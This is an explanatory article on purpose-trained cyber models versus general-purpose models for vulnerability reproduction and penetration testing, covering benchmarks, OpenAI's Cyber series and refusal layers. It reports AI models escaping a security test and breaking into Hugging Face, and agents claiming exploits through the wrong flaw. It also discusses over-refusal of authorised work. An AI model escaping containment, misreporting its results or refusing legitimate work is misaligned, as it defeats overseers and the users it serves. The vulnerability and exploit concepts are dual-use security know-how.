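# Purpose-trained cyber models and general-purpose models for penetration testing and vulnerability reproduction

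## What security testers do and how an AI agent does it

A purpose-trained cyber model is an AI language model that its developer has trained further for computer security work, so that it refuses fewer security requests, does the work better, or both. A general-purpose model is trained for many kinds of work, however good it is at security. OpenAI offers both. In November 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) described as a version of the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had trained to find flaws in software, test whether attackers could use them and help write the fixes. Human security testers did this work long before language models could, and most claims about such models use the testers' terms without explaining them.

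### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody can exploit to do harm. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *Terminology* describes this harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability: an outsider reads private data, alters data that should stay fixed, or stops the system from working. The program keeps an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, security people use "a CVE" to mean a flaw with one of these identifiers.

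A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have no patch for it. After a patch is released, machines without it are still vulnerable.

A proof of concept is an input or a small program that demonstrates a flaw, often just by making the software crash. An exploit uses the flaw to get something, such as a private file or the ability to run the attacker's own code. Some writers also call a full exploit a proof of concept, so a count of "proofs of concept" can refer to crashes or working exploits.

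### One bug, from report to deployed system

Suppose an open-source library opens pictures in an old file format, and a company uses it to make previews of the pictures its customers upload. Each file contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The library sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the caption, then copies in the number of characters given in the file without checking that they fit. A caption that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

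Noticing this flaw is called vulnerability discovery. It may come from reading the code or from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. The result is a report of a few paragraphs on where the flaw is and why it matters. The report doesn't yet show that the flaw can be triggered, because the reporter may have missed a check elsewhere in the code that rejects long captions. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US standards agency NIST, warned that automated vulnerability scanners produce many false alarms.

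AI agents now generate such reports in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a set of agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reported that they found 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours, and that other agents triggered 1,724 of these. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reported that apparently only 3% of the remaining quarter came from an incorrect analysis by the model, so failing to trigger a bug is weak evidence that the bug is not there.

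Vulnerability reproduction means producing an input or test that reliably triggers the reported flaw. For the picture library, this would be a file with an overlong caption. The tester runs the file through the versions from just before and just after the patch. If only the older one crashes, that is good evidence that the flaw is real and that the patch deals with it. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to decide which attempts pass in a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. They built both versions with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program so that it crashes with an error report when it misuses memory. According to the paper, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

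The comparison doesn't show which flaw caused the crash, since two versions of a program can differ by several repairs. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) described a task on HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, where the report concerned the code for one kind of font table but the agent's input triggered a different flaw in the code for another font format. The input passed because the newer version had repaired that flaw too. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the 1,286 passing inputs from one model's complete run, about 7%, had triggered the wrong flaw. They used a language model for much of the judging and want the verdicts checked independently. The test can also reject a correct input if the patch is incomplete, because the input then crashes both versions.

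A crash also doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything. The sanitizer halts the program at the first bad write, but the version customers use might continue and print a garbled caption. Exploit validation means showing, in an authorised setting, that the flaw gives an attacker a real gain, such as running code. In the invented case, the gain depends largely on what lies next to the caption in memory. Overwriting another picture's colours can spoil a preview, while overwriting data that controls what the program does next may let an attacker who chooses the caption steer the program, unless a protection built into modern systems prevents it.

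*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored triggering a flaw separately from exploiting it. Agents received pairs of compiled programs, from before and after a security fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20. An exploit counted only if it recovered a secret from a separate service running the vulnerable program, and people then read the record of the run to rule out shortcuts. In unsuccessful attempts, the agent often crashed the program but couldn't turn the crash into an exploit. When the researchers switched on standard protections, the agent succeeded again on only two of the 20 tasks it had previously exploited.

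OpenAI's Linux run produced far better numbers. From the 1,724 bugs they had triggered, the agents built 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user root access, meaning full control of the machine. These exploits traced back to 948 distinct flaws. But the agents attempted only the most promising bugs and worked with source code, and OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on the run. Neither result gives a general rate at which crashes become exploits.

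Even full control of a machine does not prove that the agent got in through the reported bug. Help Net Security reported that agents in an early Linux run claimed 200 root exploits, and that human reviewers found 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug. If this happened with the picture library, the maintainers would rank the caption bug as critical while the dangerous flaw elsewhere in the code went unrecorded.

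A bug can also be more serious when combined with another than it looks on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an example from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One flaw let an attacker read and overwrite memory, but only inside a walled-off area that Chrome's engineers had built to contain such attacks. The attacker needed a second flaw to get out, and OpenAI's model found both.

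The library's maintainers now know that the caption bug is serious, but the company with the preview service still can't tell whether it is at risk. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark of attacks on real systems, lists the usual reasons why a real vulnerability may not help an attacker: the flawed code does not run in the deployed configuration, the attacker's input never reaches it, or the bug does not combine with others into a useful path. The company's engineers may have switched off the old picture format years ago, or the previewer may run on an isolated machine with no customer data.

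A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems and report how it was done. Its scope is the systems and actions that the owner has authorised. Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the testers agree rules and goals and get management's written approval. In discovery, they gather information about the systems and look for likely weaknesses, which they try to exploit in the attack phase. Each success tends to reveal more of the network, so the testers return to discovery. Reporting takes place throughout the other phases. Attacking real systems can damage them or knock them offline, and Scarfone and colleagues say that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it.

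A penetration test covers more than the final check on one bug. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses, many of which are misconfigurations with no CVE. A successful test proves that a route in existed from a given starting point on the day of the test. Failing to find one proves much less, because a tester with more time or a different idea might have got in.

Red teaming is similar to penetration testing, and people often confuse the two terms. NIST defines a red team as an authorised group that emulates an adversary's attacks on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Penetration testers hired by the company would want to know whether the preview service lets an intruder in. A red team would play a particular intruder, might ignore the preview service and send a convincing email instead, and would be just as interested in whether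 anyone at the company noticed. The distinction isn't strict, since the 2008 guide already counts defenders' ability to detect attacks among the things a penetration test can measure.

### The model as an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent combines a model with a harness, which is software that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output as new text, stores what has happened so far, and enforces limits on time and on what the model can access.

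Given the report about captions, the model might start by writing a command to search the source code for the place where the library reads a caption. The harness returns the matching lines, and the model uses them to work out how the format stores the length and to write a test picture. The harness runs the library on the picture, but the file is malformed in some unrelated way, so the library rejects it before reaching the caption. The harness returns the error, and the model corrects the file and tries again. This continues until the sanitizer reports a crash or the budget runs out. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compares the agent to a developer who has the code and a bug report and must work out the triggering input alone. In that study, the agent must also decide when a submission is final.

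The harness affects the result a good deal. CyberBinGym's harness gave each agent tools for taking compiled programs apart and watching them run, a practice service to attack, and a nominal limit of 1,000 calls to the model. It also blocked general web access so that agents could not look the flaw up. Without the debugger, or with a limit of 50 calls, the same model would probably do worse.

Larger jobs use several agents in sequence. In the Linux run, one group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that low-privileged users can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents then searched those parts, reproduced the findings and built exploits. Human researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. An agent working on a less familiar system has to choose its own targets. Irregular gave models a physical phone and asked them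 to extract a file from it, starting from an app with no special permissions. The models surveyed the phone's components, narrowed them to a few candidates and studied the code of each, much as a human researcher would.

A model gets its skill from training, which developers do in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and picks up most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated kinds of attempt more likely. Tasks that a computer can score by itself, like the before-and-after crash test, are well suited to reinforcement learning.

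A purpose-trained cyber model starts from a base model that has already been through such training. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to do better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and to refuse less often. General-purpose models can already be very good at this work without that extra training. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities.

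### The same exploit in two pairs of hands

Security people call a tool or skill dual-use when it serves both attack and defence, and a working exploit is a clear example. An intruder can use one to break in. It is less obvious why the software's owner would want one, because a crash is usually enough to write a patch from. An owner with five reports can patch all five without building an exploit.

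Maintainers now receive many more bug reports than they used to. TechSpot (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 CVEs are fixed per Linux kernel release, up from roughly 500 for several years before, and attributes the rise to AI-detected bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a programme to help open-source maintainers, acknowledges that many of them must sort through more reports with the same time and staff. They have to choose what to fix first. The best evidence for putting a bug at the top is a demonstration that it gives an attacker control of the whole machine, but that demonstration is also what an attacker would most like to steal.

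Patches can also help both defenders and attackers. When Wijayadi and colleagues let an agent see the repaired program as well as the vulnerable one, its successful exploits on a 20-task subset rose from two to five. The sample is small, but it has long been known that the difference between the two versions points to the flaw. Anyone who has not yet installed the update is therefore exposed to whoever compares them.

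Scarfone and colleagues observed in 2008 that penetration testers use the tools and techniques that attackers commonly use. A tester and an intruder would use the same exploit file for the caption bug. The only difference is that the tester has the owner's authorisation, which is recorded outside the file. A model asked for such an exploit has only the request and perhaps a claim of permission that it cannot verify, so general-purpose models often refuse people who are authorised.

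## The kinds of model offered for security work

An authorised user's request can fail in two places. The first is at a system-level safeguard, which is a check outside the model. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that rates requests and answers and blocks the risky ones. The second is at the model itself, which may refuse a request that passed the classifier because its developer trained it to. A provider can switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. Removing a trained refusal usually takes more training and produces a different model, because the refusal is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

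### Five arrangements

Suppose the company with the picture previewer hires a tester, who asks a model for a working exploit for the caption bug. The model's answer depends on what the provider has changed.

Most people use a general-purpose model with ordinary safeguards. A classifier may block a penetration tester's request, or the model may decline and offer something milder, such as a script that checks which version of a library the target company runs.

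The provider can instead relax the system-level safeguards for users it has approved. The weights stay the same, so the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. For example, in Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's two access tiers for approved defenders, OpenAI removes the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests of live production systems.

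A permissive variant is a copy of the general model that its developer has trained further, mainly to refuse less. It will attempt the exploit, but with roughly the skill of its base model. If the base model can't turn the caption crash into control of the program, the permissive variant probably can't either.

A skilled variant has also been trained to do security work better. It attempts the exploit and should succeed more often, at least on the kinds of task it was trained on.

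A developer can specialise a small open model on security data and publish the weights. A tester can then run the model on their own machine, without sending the client's code to an outside provider. But the developer can't check who has downloaded the model, screen requests with a classifier, or withdraw the model later. A small model also usually has less general ability for the security training to build on.

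The permissive variant, the skilled variant and the small open model are all purpose-trained, because a developer changed each one's weights for security work. A general-purpose model with relaxed safeguards is not purpose-trained. Skill and restricted access often accompany purpose-training, but neither is part of the definition.

The words "to serve security work" are needed because developers also train general models on security requests in order to prevent misuse, and this training changes the weights too. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates OpenAI's first cyber-specific safety training to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model.

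### From fewer refusals to more skill

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who verify their identity have fewer security requests blocked. On 14 April it added a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the programme's highest tiers. OpenAI described the model as a variant of GPT-5.4 "trained to be cyber-permissive", meaning more willing to help with security work, and as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities", which sounds like a claim that it is also more skilled.

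OpenAI gave binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, as an example of a new capability in GPT-5.4-Cyber. The training may have made GPT-5.4 better at this, or GPT-5.4 may already have been able to do it and the training only stopped it from refusing. OpenAI's announcement included no scores that would show which explanation is right. The software developer Simon Willison was also unsure what OpenAI was offering, and called the announcement "difficult to follow" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). GPT-5.4-Cyber was at least more permissive than GPT-5.4, and it may also have been more skilled. OpenAI also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

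On 7 May, OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "primarily trained" the preview to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the preview is a nearly pure permissive variant. OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test, and recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access to most teams.

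OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A user asked for a proof of concept that included the exploit. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either the chat was flagged or the model declined and offered defensive checks. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user then asked for a test against a live website, the trusted-access version declined and suggested checking only systems the organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the live target and tested it successfully on the local practice server. The request did not show that the user had permission to test the website, so OpenAI has to rely on controls around the model to establish that.

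The example also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the arrangements apart. In one version of the first request, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused in its own words. If trusted access had only switched off a classifier, the model would presumably have kept refusing. OpenAI may have given approved users different instructions or a slightly different version of the model. Its description of Daybreak Blue three months later is clearer, saying that the screening outside the model is removed but the trained refusals remain.

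On 22 June OpenAI replaced the preview with what it called the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the earlier release as "permissive-only" and the new one as both more permissive and more capable. On CyberGym, the benchmark of past vulnerabilities, the new version scored 85.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On ExploitGym, where models must produce working exploits of known flaws, the new version scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%.

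These are the first figures in the series that support a claim of greater skill, but they don't prove it alone. A model that refuses a task fails it, so some of the gain on ExploitGym could come from fewer refusals. The gain was much smaller on reproducing known crashes, which is less sensitive than building exploits. Fewer refusals could explain that difference, but so could training that concentrated on exploits. OpenAI didn't report how much of the improvement came from greater skill and how much from fewer refusals. Even so, the June release is a skilled variant by OpenAI's description, so the name GPT-5.5-Cyber covers two differently trained models.

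GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and available through Daybreak Red, the access tier for purpose-trained models. OpenAI again said it had trained for both purposes, but this time it published results in which the purpose-trained model sometimes did worse than its base model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at building exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

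GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than Sol on ExploitBench, where an agent must develop a flaw in Chrome's V8 into a full exploit. Within the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol scored higher and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, so GPT-5.6-Cyber seems to have trailed partly because it works at greater length. A team with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer Sol for jobs that Sol does not refuse. To include GPT-5.6-Cyber, "skilled variant" has to mean a model that is better than its base at some security tasks, but not necessarily all.

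Journalists continued to describe the series by its permissiveness. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) called GPT-5.6-Cyber "a more cyber-permissive version" of Sol. Permissiveness was probably still the most noticeable change for customers, since GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with only 2% for Sol with Daybreak Blue.

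On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that can find flaws, confirm that attackers could use them, and keep "within the scope that researchers set". Restraint had become a selling point alongside skill. Restraint is separate from willingness to attack, because a tester wants a model that will attack the preview service on request but leave the company's payroll system alone if the scope excludes it.

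The evidence of added skill is better for GPT-6 Cyber than for the earlier models. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found that it beat its base, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, including tasks that Astra attempted without refusing, which largely rules out willingness as the explanation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every one. This result shows a large difference in willingness, but not how well Astra would have done had it tried. The article also gives results for a web penetration-testing benchmark that Astra did attempt, where GPT-6 Cyber's recall (the share of the flaws present that a tester finds) was 40.3%, against 32% for Astra.

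Much of a purpose-trained model's skill still comes from its base model. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language report, gives ExploitGym scores of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. Astra, a newer general-purpose model, beat the older purpose-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber by about 10 points, and the extra security training in GPT-6 Cyber added about 6 more. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber only with its predecessor would therefore overstate the effect of security training, because most of the gain came from a better base model. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June is not comparable with these scores, because OpenAI had moved to a new implementation of the test by August.

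OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier and plans to extend it to the whole tier. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the narrow release to concern that, in the wrong hands, the model could supercharge cyberattacks.

A week later OpenAI launched Daybreak Red Team and Daybreak Defense Factory. According to BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026), Red Team uses agents to find and confirm flaws in web applications, and Defense Factory uses GPT-6 Cyber to prepare fixes that engineers review. Both are harnesses and workflows around models, not a new kind of model, though they may outperform a model used alone. OpenAI had observed in April that elaborate harnesses improved existing models' security performance by letting them compute for longer, so a product that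 finds more flaws isn't evidence of new training.

At the start of December OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, promising "stronger performance on cyber tasks and more efficient token use" but not identifying the base model. It may be GPT-6.2 Astra, which already existed, but only the name suggests this. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had published no test results, no figure for the efficiency gain, no price and no date for general release. Eligible customers were to get early access through OpenAI's API, its coding agent Codex and Amazon's Bedrock service.

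Over eight months, OpenAI's account of what makes a model "Cyber" shifted from willingness towards skill. The shift was less clear than the May and June announcements suggest, because OpenAI had claimed added capabilities for GPT-5.4-Cyber at the start. Willingness also remained important. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests that OpenAI used to test GPT-5.6-Cyber, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August model, was trained for skill and was also the most permissive model in that comparison. By December, OpenAI could advertise GPT-6.2 Cyber on performance and cost, perhaps because customers now assumed that it would be willing.

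### Models that are hard to place

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber, is the model most likely to cause confusion. Willison described GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's response to it. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* also described it that way, and contrasted OpenAI's offer to verified defenders with Anthropic's release to a small group of major companies. Anthropic called that release Project Glasswing.

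The two models competed for some of the same work, but their developers made them differently. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that Anthropic restricted largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI trained a security variant of a general-purpose model. A definition based on access or skill would group the two together. Sorting them by training is more useful here because it separates two questions a provider has to answer: whether a model is too dangerous to release widely, and whether security testers need a different one.

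GPT-6 Astra is a highly skilled general-purpose model that OpenAI released widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first of the company's models to reach that level. The rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating two months later, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber had been rated only High. Because the base model was already rated Critical, the rise from High to Critical doesn't measure what the security training added.

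The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also concern general-purpose models. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models completed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every uninterrupted run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A setup error gave the Astra models more initial access than the researchers intended, so the result is weaker evidence about their ability to break in from outside. It is still strong evidence that a model can be very good at attacking networks without being a separate security variant.

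Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so neither is a purpose-trained variant of the other. OpenAI makes a similar distinction with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it names the access tier, Daybreak Blue, instead of giving the model a second name. If Mythos completes a security task that Fable blocks, the result reflects the difference in safeguards and is not evidence of a difference in skill.

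It is unclear whether Google trained Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber further for security work, which would make it purpose-trained, or only relaxed the safeguards around a general-purpose model. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) describes it as a model for trusted defenders, launched in September. Its name suggests that it is related to the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash, but neither the name nor the restriction to trusted defenders shows which Google did. An account of the training from Google would settle the question. Without one, comparing the two models on the same tasks with the same harness would at least show whether they differ in skill.

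The table uses each provider's description of what it changed. "Both" means that OpenAI trained the model to refuse less and to perform better.

| Model | Base | What the provider changed | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals; OpenAI also claimed new capabilities | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview (May) | GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
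| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version (June) | GPT-5.5 | Both | Verified defenders, in a limited release |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | Approved Daybreak Red users |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | GPT-6 Astra | Greater skill, fewer refusals and closer adherence to scope | Selected Daybreak Red customers at first |
| GPT-6.2 Cyber (December) | Not stated | OpenAI claims greater skill and lower token use | Eligible customers, through early access |
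| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Same model | System-level safeguards only | Approved defenders |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Itself a general-purpose model | Access only | A small group of major companies |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | One general-purpose model | Level of safeguards | Depends on the level of safeguards |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Probably Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unclear | Trusted defenders |

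## Why authorised testing is refused, and why a separate model is offered

A model can't verify that a tester is authorised, so its provider has to decide which security requests to allow based on little more than their text. Any policy will help some intruders and turn away some testers. OpenAI has acknowledged this trade-off, writing that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

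Refusals already affect defenders. In August 2026 Axios reported that many were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. A month earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. People investigating a break-in have to ask about attack code and stolen passwords, so their questions presumably looked like an attacker's.

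### The two layers of refusal

A model learns to refuse through the same kind of training that produces its other behaviours. The developer collects sensitive requests and rewards the model for declining some and answering others. The model generalises from these to new requests, so it may write a crash test for the caption bug but decline to write the exploit. The weights contain no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could edit for one customer.

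A classifier scores the conversation from outside the model, and the provider can set a different blocking threshold for each account. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI planned to train models to steer away from harmful requests while staying useful for education and defence, and to run separate detection tools that could block or reroute unsafe activity.

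With two layers, one can catch what the other misses. Suppose the classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and the model alone would comply with one in ten. If the mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. The true figure would probably be higher, because a cover story that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too.

The same arithmetic works against an honest tester. If each layer independently lets through half of the tester's legitimate requests, only a quarter get past both. Switching one layer off raises the share to half.

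Providers have more reason to be strict with more capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two cheaper models in the same family as High in cybersecurity, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities. The models that testers most want to use are therefore likely to be among those that refuse their requests most.

### How much of the refusal is in the model

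In August 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that helps to separate the two layers. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is the share of a set of sensitive requests that a model responds to. The requests involve advanced work such as chaining exploits, getting past a login (authentication bypass), and gaining more rights on a machine than its owner granted (privilege escalation). OpenAI compared three models, one of them with two kinds of access.

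| Model and access | Outside screening | Further training for security work | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | No | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Off | No | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced | Yes | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced | Yes | 95.0% |

Removing the outside screening from Sol raised its completion rate by half a percentage point. At these rates, an ordinary user who sent 200 such requests would get about three completed, and an approved defender with Daybreak Blue would get about four. No classifier blocks the defender's requests, so the other 196 or so go uncompleted because of the model itself.

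The published rates show that Sol's trained refusals alone stopped 98% of the 200 requests, so OpenAI could not have satisfied these testers by adjusting the classifier. The rates don't show that the classifier is weak. It may well flag nearly all of the requests, but removing it changes little if the model refuses them anyway. To measure the classifier's effect, OpenAI would have to use it with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which does answer such requests, and count how many still got through. Its announcement includes no such test.

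One of the example prompts OpenAI published with these results was a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. It didn't mention permission or whose computer it was. Sol declined in almost the same words with the screening on and off. GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

The large differences in the table come from training. GPT-5.5-Cyber left 42.7% of the requests uncompleted, and GPT-5.6-Cyber left 5%. A penetration test takes many requests, so the chance of meeting a refusal adds up. If a job has five sensitive steps, a refusal at any step ends it, and refusals occur at random, GPT-5.5-Cyber would finish about 6% of these jobs and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77%. Real refusals cluster on particular topics, and testers can reword a request, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they help explain why researchers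 complained of persistent refusals from a model that completed more than half of OpenAI's hardest requests.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and said that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorised researchers "preserve momentum". OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so his comment is weak evidence about customers in general, though it is consistent with the arithmetic.

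The completion rate calls for caution because it comes from an internal test that outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI's announcement gives a few sample prompts but not the full set or its size. OpenAI also built the test from sensitive requests, so Sol's 2% is not the share of a defender's daily work that Daybreak Blue supports. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, for jobs such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, and nothing in this test suggests that Sol refuses those.

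The 95% figure measures how often the model responded, not how often its responses were correct. An exploit that fails when the tester runs it could still count as a completed request.

A higher rate is also not always better, because a model that complied with every request would score 100%. To show that GPT-5.6-Cyber can tell legitimate work from abuse, OpenAI would need to report how often the model declines requests that even an approved tester should not make, such as an attack on a hospital that never agreed to a test.

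Sol might also have completed more tasks if the prompts had given more context. If the other prompts resemble the Mac example, they contain none of the details that a real tester could give, such as the client's name and the agreed scope. But an intruder could write the same details, so a higher completion rate would not necessarily mean that Sol had become better at recognising authorised work.

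Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) gives three rates for GPT-6 Cyber: 100% for general safety and patching requests, 96% for building exploits and 97% for authorised red teaming. It doesn't connect these to the August test, so the move from 95% to 96% or 97% is not evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is more willing than GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also gives no rates for GPT-6 Astra, the base model, on the same requests. The 100% is probably the least informative of the three, because general-purpose models already accept most patching work.

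### What refusals do to a benchmark score

Most security benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model solved. A model can fail a task because it refused or because it tried and couldn't do it, and the score combines the two:

observed score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

In an invented benchmark of 100 exploit-building tasks, a skilled general-purpose model attempts 30 and solves 24, while a weaker but more permissive model attempts 95 and solves 38. The skilled model solves 80% of the tasks it attempts and the weaker one 40%, but their scores on the whole benchmark are 24% and 38%. The weaker model is the better choice for a tester who needs the work done now, since it delivers more exploits. But the ranking is misleading for a government trying to judge what the models could do for somebody who had got round the refusals.

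The skilled model might not score 80% if it stopped refusing, because the 30 tasks it accepted are probably milder and may also be easier. It is fairer to compare the two models on those 30 tasks. If the weaker model solved 10 of them, the skilled model is clearly better at that kind of task, but how it would do on the other 70 is still unknown.

The formula also shows that a fairly low refusal rate could explain some published gains. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally skilled and GPT-5.5-Cyber attempted every task, GPT-5.5 would get its score by attempting about 66% of them. On CyberGym, where the scores were much closer, it would have to attempt about 96%. Both shares are believable, so the scores are compatible with either no gain in skill or a substantial one.

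Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, so the comparison with GPT-6 Cyber there reflects the first factor in the formula, whether a model attempts the task. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most of the tasks that Astra attempts, which concerns the second factor, success on attempted tasks. A tester would still want to know on which tasks GPT-6 Cyber does better.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an attempt. A model asked for an exploit may instead provide a script that checks software versions, as GPT-5.5 offered to do in one of OpenAI's examples in May. An agent might also work on a task for hours and decline only the last step. If evaluators record such cases as failed attempts, they will underestimate the model's skill. They could avoid most of this confusion by reading the logs and reporting refusals separately.

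### The argument for a separate model

The rough case for a separate model begins with testers who need output that would be harmful in other hands. A prompt cannot prove that they have permission, but identity checks and a signed agreement can partly prove it. The provider would like to help people who pass these checks, but a refusal trained into the weights is hard to remove for one account. It therefore trains a second model that only those people can use, and also makes it better at security work.

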